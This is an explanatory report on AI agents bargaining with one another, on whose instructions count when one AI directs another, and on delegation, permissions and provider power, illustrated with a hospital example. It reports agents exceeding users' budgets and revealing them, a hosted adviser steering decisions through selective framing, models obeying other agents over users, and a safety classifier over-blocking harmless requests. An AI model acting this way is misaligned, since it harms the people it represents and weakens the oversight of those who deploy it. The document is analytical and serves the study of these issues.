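### Shoppers with a budget

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared a wider range of models, though older ones. Nine models took turns as buyer and seller in simulated sales of electronics, vehicles and property. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The buyer had one of five budgets, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost.

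To measure the effect of unequal agents, the researchers took DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and compared 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal:

| Buyer | Seller | Average discount off retail price | Change in average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | (baseline) |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |
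| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −6.9% |

The 14.1% is a fall in price, although Zhu and colleagues and Stanford HAI's article about the study, *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), describe it as a loss of profit. The seller's costs stay the same, so profit falls by much more than 14.1%. If a product costs $80 to supply and sells for $100, a 14% lower price cuts the profit from $20 to $6. The average payment was around $1.4 million, so expensive property dominates the last column, and the discounts are a better guide to ordinary purchases.

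In this experiment, a weak agent cost sellers more than it cost buyers. Changing the buyer's model moved the discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. A small shop with a poor agent might therefore lose more than a shopper with one, although in Project Deal the effect was about equal for buyers and sellers.

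Some agents also broke their instructions by exceeding the buyer's budget. Qwen2.5-7B did so in 11.8% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, and the other seven models in 0.4% to 4.8%. In an example from Stanford HAI, a buyer has $500 for an iPhone that normally costs $1,000, and the agent buys it for $900. Every violation happened when the budget was below the retail price, so the risk falls on people with little to spend.

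Buyers with larger budgets tended to accept any price they could afford. Their average discounts were nearly 9 percentage points smaller with the largest budgets than with the smallest. Some weaker models told the seller their budget and then paid more than the retail price.

### A larger surplus and a larger share

In these sales, a better price for one side is worse for the other. Many negotiations also let the agents increase their joint surplus, for instance by giving each side the items it values most. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran over 5,000 such games with more than 30 models. The agents divided up items, negotiated treaties or decided which shared projects to fund. More capable agents increased the joint surplus and also took more from weaker agents.

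The weaker side can gain or lose overall. Suppose two weak agents create a surplus of 60 and split it equally, so each gets 30. A stronger agent then replaces one of them and raises the surplus to 100. The remaining weak agent is better off if it gets 35 but worse off if it gets 25. Zhang and colleagues find that play changes from fair to exploitative within the range of current leading models. They conclude that choosing a more capable agent does not guarantee that nobody ends up worse off.

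*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), a Princeton thesis on the same three games, uses the Nash bargaining solution as the standard of fairness for the first two. This solution is the outcome that maximises the product of both sides' gains over their outside options. If one side gets x of a fixed surplus S and the other gets S − x, the product x(S − x) is largest when they split the surplus equally.

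The two accounts differ on which games protect a weaker agent. The thesis finds the strongest signs of exploitation when agents divide items or negotiate treaties, while Zhang and colleagues' conference version finds that treaty bargaining is less affected by capability gaps than the other two games. Giving a model more computation for thinking did not reliably improve its bargaining. One version of *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* reports that extra capability does not always improve an agent's results under strong competition.

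### Provider, patience and bargaining position

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) question whether capability predicts who gains. They ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each, a buyer and a seller negotiated a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low.

More capable models created more value. When each model bargained with a copy of itself, the three companies' flagships achieved 98.9% of the possible surplus and the weakest three models achieved 91.0%. The weakest models also agreed to a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the flagships never did. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only two models without a reasoning mode, accounted for nearly all of these contracts.

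But when flagships from different companies met, the split depended on which model was buying and which was selling. Liang and Xu's figures give the following shares of the surplus for the buyer:

| Buyer | GPT-5.2 sells | Gemini-3-Pro sells | Qwen3-Max sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 43% | 66% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 54% | 54% | 79% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59% | 61% | 91% |

Qwen3-Max was the best buyer against every seller and the worst seller against every buyer. GPT-5.2 was the worst buyer but the best or nearly the best seller. Each model seems better suited to one role, so a company that needed both might do best with a Qwen model for buying and an OpenAI model for selling.

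Liang and Xu conclude that a model's provider is a better predictor of who gains than its capability rank. However, all three models in the table are flagships, so the table cannot show that the provider outweighs a large capability gap. In their direct test of unequal models, GPT-5.2 took about 59% of the surplus against the smaller GPT-5-mini, averaged over both roles. When flagships from different companies bargained, the winner took 54% to 59% by the same measure. The provider and a moderate capability gap therefore mattered about equally.

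Patience had a larger effect than either. Liang and Xu gave each agent a discount factor, the fraction of a deal's value that survives each round of delay. With a factor of 0.9, the deal loses 10% of its value per round, and with 0.4 it loses 60%. An agent that loses little by waiting has less reason to accept a poor offer. In a classic model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, the side that proposes first gets (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂) of the surplus, where δ₁ is its own discount factor and δ₂ is the other side's. A first proposer with a factor of 0.9 against 0.4 gets 94%, and with the factors reversed it gets 16%. The AI models' results shifted in the same direction, but by less. Buyers got about 71% of the surplus when they were the patient side and 40% when they were the impatient one.

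In Liang and Xu's analysis, patience, capability, demand and who proposed first together explained only 15% of the variation in the split. Patience accounted for 90% of that 15%, or about 14% of the total variation. The analysis left out the provider.

Even so, a user can change an agent's patience simply by changing its instructions. The hospital could tell a weak agent to bargain as if delay hardly mattered. In the experiment, though, both agents knew both discount factors, while a real provider's agent could doubt that the hospital was patient. Hard-bargaining instructions had no reliable effect in Project Deal, perhaps because they changed how the agents talked more than what they would accept.

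Other models have made little use of their bargaining position. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models negotiate the sale of a house worth $225,000 to the seller and $235,000 to the buyer. People given the same task typically settled at $230,000. The researchers then varied each side's outside option and time pressure. With details of the house in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini settled at a median of $225,000 whichever side had the advantage. For o4-mini, the median was $235,000 when the buyer was strong and about $226,000 when the seller was strong, although a stronger buyer should pay less.

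Shah and colleagues conclude that better models do not negotiate better. Their evidence is limited for such a broad claim, since they tested only four small models, each bargaining only against itself, and Liang and Xu's newer models did respond to patience. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) claims more modestly that improving general capability is not enough to guarantee rational or fair outcomes, which is consistent with both studies.

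### Agentic inequality

In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) use the term for the gaps that could open up, both in power and in how well people fare, when some have more or better AI agents than others and some have none. They argue that it differs from earlier technological divides because a user with many agents is more like the head of a workforce than the owner of a better tool, and because the agents compete directly with one another.

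Small losses add up when an agent handles everything a person buys. A household that spends $30,000 a year through an agent that pays 2% too much loses about $600. Sharp and colleagues expect people with fewer resources to rely more on their agents, which would expose them more to losses from a weak agent.

This inequality may be no worse than what exists now. People already hire lawyers and financial advisers of very different quality. A cheap agent may also help someone who would otherwise never have haggled, though Project Deal could not test this because it had no group that traded without an agent. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) leaves open whether agentic inequality is more troubling than existing kinds, and argues that agents could greatly reduce the power online platforms have over their users.

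### Do the proposed remedies fit the evidence?

The simplest remedy is disclosure. Jiaxin Pei, one of Zhu's co-authors, told Stanford HAI that firms should be more open about their use of AI, possibly through policy. Project Deal supports also telling users which model represents them, since people who saw the results of all four markets could not reliably work out which model had represented them. The model's name alone would not be enough, because a user who knew only that Qwen3-Max was a flagship model would not expect it to sell so badly. Separate test results for buying and selling would be more useful.

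The hospital should know which model it has, but telling the provider could backfire. If the provider's agent knew that the hospital's model reveals its budget when asked, it would have a good reason to ask.

A second remedy is a minimum quality of representation. Sharp and colleagues discuss a public agent, subsidies for private ones, and *universal basic agency*, the idea that justice entitles everyone to an agent good enough to be useful. The evidence for a minimum is strongest where it prevents outright errors. Much of this protection doesn't even need a better model, because a short program can block any purchase above the user's budget. Such a program would have stopped every budget violation in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. (A contract whose profit depends on uncertain demand is harder to check, but a program can still estimate the expected profit.)

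A minimum would do less to narrow the gap between good agents and better ones. GPT-5-mini rarely makes gross errors, but it got only 41% of the surplus against GPT-5.2. The minimum would also have to rise as the best agents improved. If a single provider supplied the public agent, the people using that agent would depend on that provider.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* mentions a related proposal for credentials that let an agent deal only with others of similar capability. This might suit a marketplace like Anthropic's, where a Haiku agent could look for another Haiku agent. It suits a shopper less well, because the only seller of a product may have a much stronger agent. Matching by general capability would also treat Qwen3-Max and Gemini-3-Pro as equals, although Gemini got 79% when it bought from Qwen. The credentials would need to reflect how well an agent bargains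 as a buyer and as a seller.

Market rules can reduce the advantage of skill for everyone at once, but they can also create new advantages. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which agents for customers dealt with agents for restaurants and contractors. All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable as a good offer. A marketplace could remove the advantage of speed by collecting offers until a deadline and then showing them all in random order.

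Limiting what agents can say is less promising. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers, the share of the surplus won by buyers running on GPT-5-mini rose from 42% to 51%, but with Google's two stronger models the seller's share grew. Such a rule would therefore help some companies' customers and hurt others, and would not necessarily help the weaker agent.

The most effective rule would remove bargaining altogether. If the provider has to charge every hospital the same posted price, a hospital with a poor agent cannot pay more than one with a good agent. But some worthwhile sales would no longer happen. Suppose a consultation costs the provider $4 and the posted price is $8. A small hospital that values it at $6 will not buy, although a negotiated price of $5 would have left both sides better off. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when both sides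 have private limits and it is uncertain whether a sale is worthwhile, no voluntary trading rule can guarantee every worthwhile sale without an outside subsidy.

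## Whose instructions count when one AI system directs another?

Under the rules that Anthropic and OpenAI have published for their models, whether an AI system's instructions count depends on its role, not on how capable it is. A weak model can direct a strong one. Other systems do not have to obey a strong model that only gives advice, and agents that bargain for different people do not have to obey each other.

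### Roles in Claude's constitution

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes the values and behaviour the company wants its Claude models to have. It lists three kinds of principal: Anthropic itself, *operators* (the businesses and developers that build products on Claude) and *users* (whoever talks to Claude through those products). Each usually gets more trust than the next, although users have some protections that operators cannot remove.

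Everything else that reaches Claude comes from outside this group, including web pages, files, tool results, and people or agents who act for someone else. Claude should treat any instructions from these sources as information. If a user shares an email containing an instruction to delete a folder, Claude should take note of it and then do what the user wants.

The same roles apply when every party is a copy of Claude. An orchestrator acts as operator, user or both for its subagents, and it treats what they send back as information rather than orders. An agent that negotiates with Claude for another person is not Claude's principal either, even if it is also a copy of Claude. Claude should be courteous to such an agent if it is courteous in return, but Claude need not follow its instructions and can treat it with suspicion if it shows ill intent.

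Suppose both of the hospital's models followed these rules. When the weaker on-site model asks the stronger hosted model about a dose, the on-site model is the user, so it directs the hosted model and treats the reply as information. If the hospital made the hosted model the orchestrator instead, the on-site model would follow its instructions, even though neither model's ability had changed.

Anthropic bases the order of trust on responsibility and accountability as well as role. Operators must accept its usage policies, which makes them responsible for appropriate use of Claude on their platforms. An orchestrating model has accepted no such terms, so its authority has to come from the people who deployed it. A practical argument against letting ability decide is that models often can't tell who is an expert. In the experiments on group discussion, the word "expert" was enough to sway them.

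A rule based on roles need not make a model's decisions less accurate, because it governs only whose instructions the model follows, not whose information it believes. Anthropic allows Claude to trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault. The on-site model can likewise adopt the hosted model's dose because the hosted model is usually right about doses. In the philosophers' terms, a system can be a theoretical authority because of its ability, but it becomes a practical authority only through its role.

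A principal's authority over an AI system has limits. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse seriously unethical instructions, even from Anthropic, but to comply with a genuine request from the company to stop. Anthropic also asks Claude not to join other AIs, including copies of itself, in unsafe conduct. A subagent should therefore refuse if its orchestrator tells it to switch off a hospital's audit log. Refusing matters especially among copies of one model, because they are likely to find the same bad argument convincing, so their agreement is weak evidence that the argument is sound.

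### OpenAI's chain of command

The October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) ranks instructions in a *chain of command*. Root rules, which nobody can override, come first, followed by OpenAI's system-level rules, developers' instructions, users' instructions and, finally, guidelines, which are defaults that context can override. The model's own earlier messages, tool outputs and quoted text have no authority unless someone higher in the chain delegates some to them.

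This ranking has no separate level for messages from other agents. A message's authority depends on its label, which the application sets. The "user" label covers end users and is also a catch-all for data that a developer wants to give the model. If the hospital's software labels the on-site model's request as a user message, an OpenAI model receiving it should treat it as a user's request. The OpenAI model doesn't have to follow the same request if it is labeled as tool output.

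Advice from a stronger model would usually arrive as tool output, but a user can implicitly delegate authority to it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a clarification of this point among the October 2025 changes. For example, a user who asks for a new feature in a program normally wants the model to follow instructions in the project's files. The model should follow instructions that are low-risk and clearly intended, ignore unrelated ones, and ask about any that might be intended but could have serious side effects. A hospital that tells its on-site model to get antibiotic doses from the hosted model has arguably given the hosted model authority over the dose, but not authority to request the patient's full record in the same reply.

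OpenAI set stricter rules for passing work on. A model must not create subagents unless its instructions authorise it to. It must work within an agreed scope, which might list the tools it can use, its spending limit and the latest time it can act. Every scope needs a shutdown timer, and when the timer runs out the model must stop until someone confirms a new scope. Its subagents, and any they create, must work under the same scope and obey later changes to it, including an order to stop.

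OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI added explicit guidance on supporting human oversight and correction.

A change to the rule on side effects could affect delegation. The 2025 version counted handing work to a subagent as a side effect, and a root rule required the model to minimize side effects. Controlling side effects is now a user-level principle, which users and developers can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but he also reports Claude Opus's assessment that it makes no functional difference, given what users could already do.

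Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI calls its document a target that is usually up to three months ahead of how its models currently behave. Some models may also obey a request from another agent that they would refuse from a user.

### Where the roles are unclear

Anthropic leaves open whether an orchestrator is an operator, a user or both, which can affect how readily a subagent should follow its instructions. Claude should generally follow an operator's unexplained restriction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it, but should give users somewhat less latitude. Suppose an orchestrator tells a subagent to leave drug prices out of a report to a physician. The subagent should probably comply if the orchestrator is its operator, but it has more reason to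 ask why if the orchestrator is only a user. Anthropic asks Claude to use discernment when roles are ambiguous and expects to publish more detailed guidance.

Roles also don't show where an idea came from. Suppose the hosted model is the orchestrator, and one of its subagents finds a web page that recommends twice the normal dose. The hosted model should treat this as information. But if it believes the page and tells the on-site model to order the double dose, the on-site model receives an unreliable claim as an instruction from its principal, even though every model followed the rule about roles.

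OpenAI's rule on subagents has different weaknesses. A model can't ensure that another company's agent will stop when told to. It can only choose agents whose operators enforce such orders. Requiring the same scope for all agents can also give subagents more authority than they need. In one of OpenAI's examples, a model books a business trip to London with a budget of $4,000. A subagent that only books the airport transfer could then spend the whole budget, though it might need just $150.

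### Authority, responsibility and accountability

Tomašev and colleagues use a wider definition, in which delegation transfers responsibility and accountability as well as authority. Responsibility is the duty to see that the work is done properly, and accountability is the duty to answer for the result. In a chain of agents, different parties can hold each of the three. For example, the hosted model's subagent might have the authority to choose the formula for a dose, while the hosted model is responsible for the recommendation and the hospital is accountable to the patient.

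A careful delegator first assesses the task and its risks. It then splits up the work if necessary, finds an agent with suitable abilities, and specifies the agent's role and limits. It monitors progress, adjusts the arrangement if something changes, and finally checks that the result meets the conditions it set.

How much control the delegator keeps should depend on the task. A dose calculation is easy to verify, so a hospital can give it to an agent it hardly knows and check the answer. A drug infusion is hard to reverse, so the hospital should keep tighter control over the order to start one. Delegating a long treatment plan exposes more private data, because the agent needs much of the patient's history.

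Tomašev and colleagues describe four options for an agent with a task. It can do the work itself, use a subagent whose abilities it knows fully, go to an outside agent it already trusts, or try one it has never worked with. An unfamiliar agent may be cheap to hire but expensive to check. If it charges $1 but needs $4 of checking, a trusted agent that charges $3 and needs $1 of checking is the better choice.

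The delegator's trust should match the other agent's actual ability. The delegator also needs to know its own ability, since it could do the task itself. Both abilities are hard to judge because current models tend to be overconfident, and established trust in automated systems can collapse after one unexpected error.

In a chain, the delegator also depends on agents it did not choose. Suppose the hosted model is right 95% of the time when it works alone, but it now passes half its cases to a subagent that is right 80% of the time, without checking the subagent's answers. The on-site model then gets answers that are right only 87.5% of the time, although it still appears to be consulting a system that is right 95% of the time.

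Tomašev and colleagues use *zone of indifference*, a term from the study of organisations, for the range of instructions that someone carries out without thinking critically about them. They argue that this zone is very wide in current AI systems, because a model complies with nearly anything that doesn't trigger its safety filters. Each agent in a chain can then act as an "unthinking router rather than a responsible actor" and pass a subtle misunderstanding on to the next.

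Suppose three agents in a row each have a 30% chance of noticing that an instruction does not match what the hospital wanted. If they check independently, there is a 66% chance that at least one will notice. But if each assumes the others have checked, and its chance of noticing falls to 5%, the overall chance is only 14%. Each agent may do its own part correctly while nobody is responsible for the instruction as a whole.

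Under the proposed remedy, "dynamic cognitive friction", agents should question an instruction, or ask a person to verify it, when it is allowed but too ambiguous in context. But because most instructions are fine, most of these queries could be false alarms. If 5 in 1,000 instructions are bad, and an agent questions 80% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones, it will raise about 104 queries, of which only 4 concern a bad instruction. Staff who receive that many false alarms may stop reading the queries.

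### Permissions that can only shrink

The hospital also needs a way to enforce the limits of the authority it delegates. In 2025 Tobin South and colleagues proposed *authenticated delegation*, which extends the standards that already let people log in to one website with an account from another. An agent carries credentials that identify it and the person it acts for, and that specify what that person has allowed it to do. A pharmacy's ordering system can check these credentials with cryptography, so it doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of its authority.

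The credentials can carry the kinds of limits the hospital placed on its on-site model in the first example. They can specify which actions the agent may take (*scoped* delegation), in what circumstances (*conditional*), how many more times agents can pass the permission on (*depth-limited*) and how many members of a group must agree (*group*).

*Attenuation* is the rule that permissions may shrink but never grow as agents pass them down a chain. An agent can pass on only actions that it may take itself, and the new permission can't last longer than the original. The number of further steps allowed must also fall by at least one each time. So if an agent holds a permission that ends at 7 a.m. and allows two further steps, it can pass on one that ends at 6 a.m. and allows one further step, but not one that ends at 8 a.m. Under attenuation, the travel assistant could give the transfer subagent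 a limit of $150 instead of $4,000. Similarly, Anthropic's written rules let an operator give users as much control over Claude's behaviour as the operator has, but no more.

Spending limits need an additional rule. If the travel assistant gives each of five subagents a $4,000 limit, none of them has a higher limit than the assistant, but together they could spend $20,000. The payment system therefore has to track total spending as well as check each permission.

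Withdrawing a permission can also be slow. If the hospital cancels a permission at 2 a.m. but a system further down the chain checks only its expiry time of 7 a.m., the permission will work for another five hours. The hospital could require every system to check with it before each action, but then the systems would have to stop if the connection failed. Or it could issue permissions that expire after ten minutes and renew them as needed, which would limit how long a cancelled one could still work.

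### One chain in the hospital

Suppose a patient on an antibiotic has a drop in kidney function overnight, and the hospital wants its on-site model to adjust the dose with help from the hosted model and one of its subagents. A chain of permissions and records could look like this:

| Link | What it may do | What it may pass on | What record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, through a named physician | Prescribe any approved drug | Antibiotic orders on one ward until 7 a.m., and two further steps for advice only | The signed permission, with its limits |
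| On-site model | Read the patient's record and order antibiotics for up to 14 days | Selected facts without the patient's name, a request for a dose, and one further step | What it sent, the reply it got, and the order it placed |
| Hosted model | Read those facts and recommend a dose | The weight, kidney result and drug name, with no further steps | What it gave the subagent, what came back, and what it recommended |
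| Subagent | Look up the drug and calculate a dose | Nothing | The numbers it used, its source, and its result |

The on-site model sends the facts to the hosted model, which delegates a calculation to its subagent and returns the result. The on-site model then places the order. Before accepting it, the ordering system checks that the on-site model has a valid permission from the physician and that the drug, ward, length and time all fall within it. If the hosted model or its subagent tried to place the order directly, the system would refuse it.

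The records help the hospital find the source of a mistake. Suppose the patient weighs 60 kilograms and should get 5 milligrams per kilogram, or 300 milligrams, but the order is for 450, the right dose for someone who weighs 90 kilograms. If the on-site model's record shows that it sent a weight of 60, the error happened at the provider's end. The provider's records would then show whether the hosted model passed on the wrong weight or the subagent misread the right one.

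But the hospital keeps only half of these records. It needs the provider's cooperation to trace the mistake past the hosted model, and the provider has a reason to be unhelpful if the mistake was its own. Some advice is also hidden from the customer, as with the encrypted replies from Anthropic's newer advisor. The contract should therefore settle who keeps each record and who can read it. (Legal liability for the mistake is a further matter.)

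### What attenuation cannot do

Attenuation limits only the permissions that pass down the chain. The hosted model may also have permissions from its provider, for instance to search the web or store conversations, and the hospital can't remove these by giving it a narrow task. Data is harder to control than permission because a recipient can keep a copy. When the permission expires at 7 a.m., the hosted model can no longer get the kidney result from the on-site model, but the provider may still have the copy it received at 3 a.m.

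Limiting a model's access doesn't limit its influence either. In the hospital's chain, the hosted model cannot order anything, but if the on-site model follows its recommendations for 95 of 100 antibiotic orders, the hosted model has real authority over those 95.

An adviser can influence a decision without saying anything false. If four antibiotics would work and the hosted model mentions only two, the on-site model will probably choose one of those two. The hosted model could also describe one drug's side effects in detail and the other's in a single phrase. No access rule would prevent this, because the hospital has allowed the hosted model to send text.

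The on-site model's permissions limit this influence. The hosted model can't get the hospital to give a patient an opioid if the on-site model can't order one, and it can't get a 20-day course ordered when the ordering system rejects anything over 14 days. So if the hospital wants to limit the harm from bad advice, it should restrict what the on-site model can do. Further restricting the hosted model's access will protect patients' data, but it will do little to prevent a bad order and may make the advice worse.

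An executor with broad permissions can handle every task, but one persuasive adviser can then affect all of them. For example, a hospital's on-site model might be able to order drugs, discharge patients and pay invoices. The hospital could instead run separate sessions with separate permissions, so that bad advice in a session about antibiotics cannot lead to a discharge.

### Limiting influence

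The most direct protection is to require separate approval for steps that are hard to undo. Tomašev and colleagues argue that irreversible tasks need stricter "liability firebreaks", points in a chain where someone has to take responsibility before the work continues. They also want steeper authority gradients for these tasks, which conflicts with their own warning that a steep gradient can stop a junior party from raising concerns. A hospital could avoid the conflict by letting a junior party block an irreversible step but not order one.

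The approval has to be independent of the adviser. Suppose the on-site model accepts 40% of the hosted model's bad recommendations, and a physician judging from the patient's record would accept 30%. If their errors are unrelated, 12% get through both checks. But if the physician reads the hosted model's persuasive explanation first and then accepts 80% of the bad recommendations that the on-site model accepted, 32% get through. The physician should form an opinion from the record before reading the advice.

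Requiring two of three physicians to agree only modestly reduces the share of bad orders accepted. If each physician would independently accept 30% of bad orders, the group accepts about 22%. The main benefit is that fewer good orders get blocked. If each physician wrongly refuses 5% of good orders, the group refuses only about 0.7%. Requiring all three to agree would let through 2.7% of bad orders but would block about 14% of good ones.

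People also have limited time. A physician who had to approve 200 steps during an eight-hour night shift would have less than two and a half minutes for each, even if they did nothing else. OpenAI warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions can teach them to confirm everything automatically. If only 12 of the 200 steps are hard to reverse, the physician could spend five minutes on each of those and finish in an hour. The hospital would then rely on automatic limits and later corrections for the other 188.

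A little preparation can make some irreversible steps reversible. OpenAI recommends making backups, doing a dry run first, and writing down how to undo an action. The on-site model might hold a new order for ten minutes so that a nurse can cancel it before the pharmacy prepares the drug. This wouldn't work for a drug that the patient needs immediately.

The hospital can also measure the hosted model's influence directly by having the on-site model record its choice before it asks for advice and again afterwards. If the choice changes in 180 of 1,000 cases, a physician can review a sample of those 180 to see whether the advice improved the decisions. A sudden rise to 400 after an update to the hosted model would be a reason to investigate. However, a model that commits to an answer first may compromise between that answer and better advice, as the expert's teammates did in the survival tasks.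 The method also misses cases where the hosted model confirms a wrong choice.

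## Who holds power when a local system depends on a stronger central one?

The provider of a central system mostly controls what advice a local system gets, and whoever runs the local system mostly controls what is done with that advice. The balance of power between them depends largely on how well each could manage without the other. When a single hospital runs the local system, it usually depends on the provider more than the provider depends on it.

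### What the provider controls

The hospital's hosted model cannot order drugs, but the company that provides it can replace the model, raise its price, refuse questions, keep what the hospital sends and end the service.

Providers routinely replace models. According to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), Google planned to send requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash to newer models automatically from 1 December 2026. A hospital that used one of them would keep getting answers, but from a model it might never have tested. At OpenAI, requests for a retired model fail. The company gave six months' notice that it would remove GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 from its API (the interface other programs use to reach its models) on 11 December 2026. According to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), customers' fine-tuned versions stop working the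 same day. A failed request is more disruptive than a quiet substitution, but the hospital would notice it. Either way, the hospital has to test the replacement, even if it is better overall, because models differ so much in when they ask for help.

Replacing a model can also change what the customer pays. GPT-5 mini cost $0.25 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens, while OpenAI's recommended replacement costs $1 and $5. For a hospital that sends 500 million tokens a month and receives 50 million, the monthly cost would rise from $225 to $750. If OpenAI's smaller GPT-6 Luna were good enough, the cost would fall to $75. Providers have more power over the price of their top models, which have fewer substitutes. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 at $10 and $50, which Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* notes was twice the price of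 Claude Opus 4.8. The same workload would cost $7,500 a month on Fable 5. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it kept the base price but made reusing material the model had already processed 75% cheaper, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

Refusals matter more to a hospital than to most customers. When Fable 5 launched, VKTR reported that Anthropic would temporarily send most biology and chemistry requests to the older Opus 4.8 because it was worried about misuse by well-resourced attackers. A hospital, which asks about these subjects constantly, could choose the strongest model available and still get most of its answers from a weaker one.

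The provider also receives every query. VKTR reported that Anthropic introduced 30-day data retention with the same launch. Axios reported that in September the company announced safeguards for businesses, which it said were equivalent to keeping no data but still let it police misuse. Even without patients' names, a month of queries could show which drugs a hospital is short of and how much it relies on the service. A provider that studied them would know a good deal about the worst terms the hospital would accept in its next contract.

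### Withdrawing access

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended it three days later. After learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around the model's safeguards, the US government had ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, access to Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 came back on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension.

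Anthropic couldn't warn its customers because it had no warning itself. The order arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was, and said its tests showed that several weaker models could do what the researchers had reported, but it still had to comply. A government can therefore force a provider to cut off its customers, so even a hospital that trusts its provider completely still depends on the provider's government.

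The suspension probably did little lasting harm, since few customers could have come to rely on the model in three days and Anthropic's other models kept working. The model returned with tighter restrictions, including a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic acknowledged that this classifier flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests than before. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user. Some users complained that the model now blocked basic biology questions, according to *Fables return and fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

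The second case began as a commercial dispute. Cursor is a programming tool that lets developers choose among models from several companies. SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it intended to stop supplying Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that OpenAI was not confident SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms, since Elon Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had broken them. The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited period after a change of owner. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided for, 76 days, but decided not to give Cursor any new models in the meantime.

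The cutoff never happened. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that OpenAI extended Cursor's access on 12 November without naming a new deadline. On 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, the agreement keeps OpenAI's models in the tool, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, and adds the flagship model Astra. OpenAI also got stronger protections over how SpaceX may use its models and their outputs.

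OpenAI gained something from a threat it never carried out, though neither company has published enough to show how much. TechCrunch, as cited by Clubic, guessed that OpenAI changed course because it wanted more revenue before its stock market listing and because it might become a customer of SpaceX's data centres. A hospital would probably have found the same notice much harder to reverse, since it has no data centres to offer.

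Cursor could also do without OpenAI. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reported that Cursor co-founder Michael Truell put OpenAI's share of its traffic at about 5%, and that Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor. Developers could have connected their own OpenAI accounts, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) points out that this would not have worked for autocomplete or background agents. Even so, Truell complained that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform "to be neutral infrastructure for our business", according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026).

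### What the local side controls

The hospital holds the patient's record, but this gives it little bargaining power, because withholding a kidney test result makes the advice worse for its own patient. The records give it more power over the long run, because a provider that wants to improve its medical models with real cases needs hospitals' permission, and a hospital can ask for a lower price or better terms in return.

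The hospital takes the final action, so the provider cannot make it treat anyone. But real authority shifts to the provider if the hospital accepts nearly every recommendation.

Being able to switch providers quickly gives the hospital more leverage than its data or its final say. During the Fable 5 suspension, a hospital that had already tested another model, from Anthropic or another company, could have switched to it the same evening. But a second American provider would be little help to a hospital in Bonn if a future order covered every advanced American model. The hospital's remaining protection would then be a model on its own server, which no provider can retire.

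### How much does the fallback cost?

In the earlier antibiotic example, the on-site model chose correctly 70% of the time and the hosted model 90%. If the hospital normally consulted the hosted model for 40 patients a day, a 19-day suspension would affect 760 decisions and lead to about 152 more wrong antibiotic choices. A fallback that was right 85% of the time would cut the additional errors to about 38.

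A good fallback strengthens the hospital's bargaining position even if the hospital never uses it. Suppose a wrong antibiotic costs the hospital $50, and consulting the central system raises the chance of a right choice from 70% to 90%. Leaving aside delay and privacy, the hospital would pay up to $10 per consultation. If its own model improved to 80%, it would pay at most $5. If each consultation costs the provider $4, the surplus they bargain over would shrink from $6 to $1.

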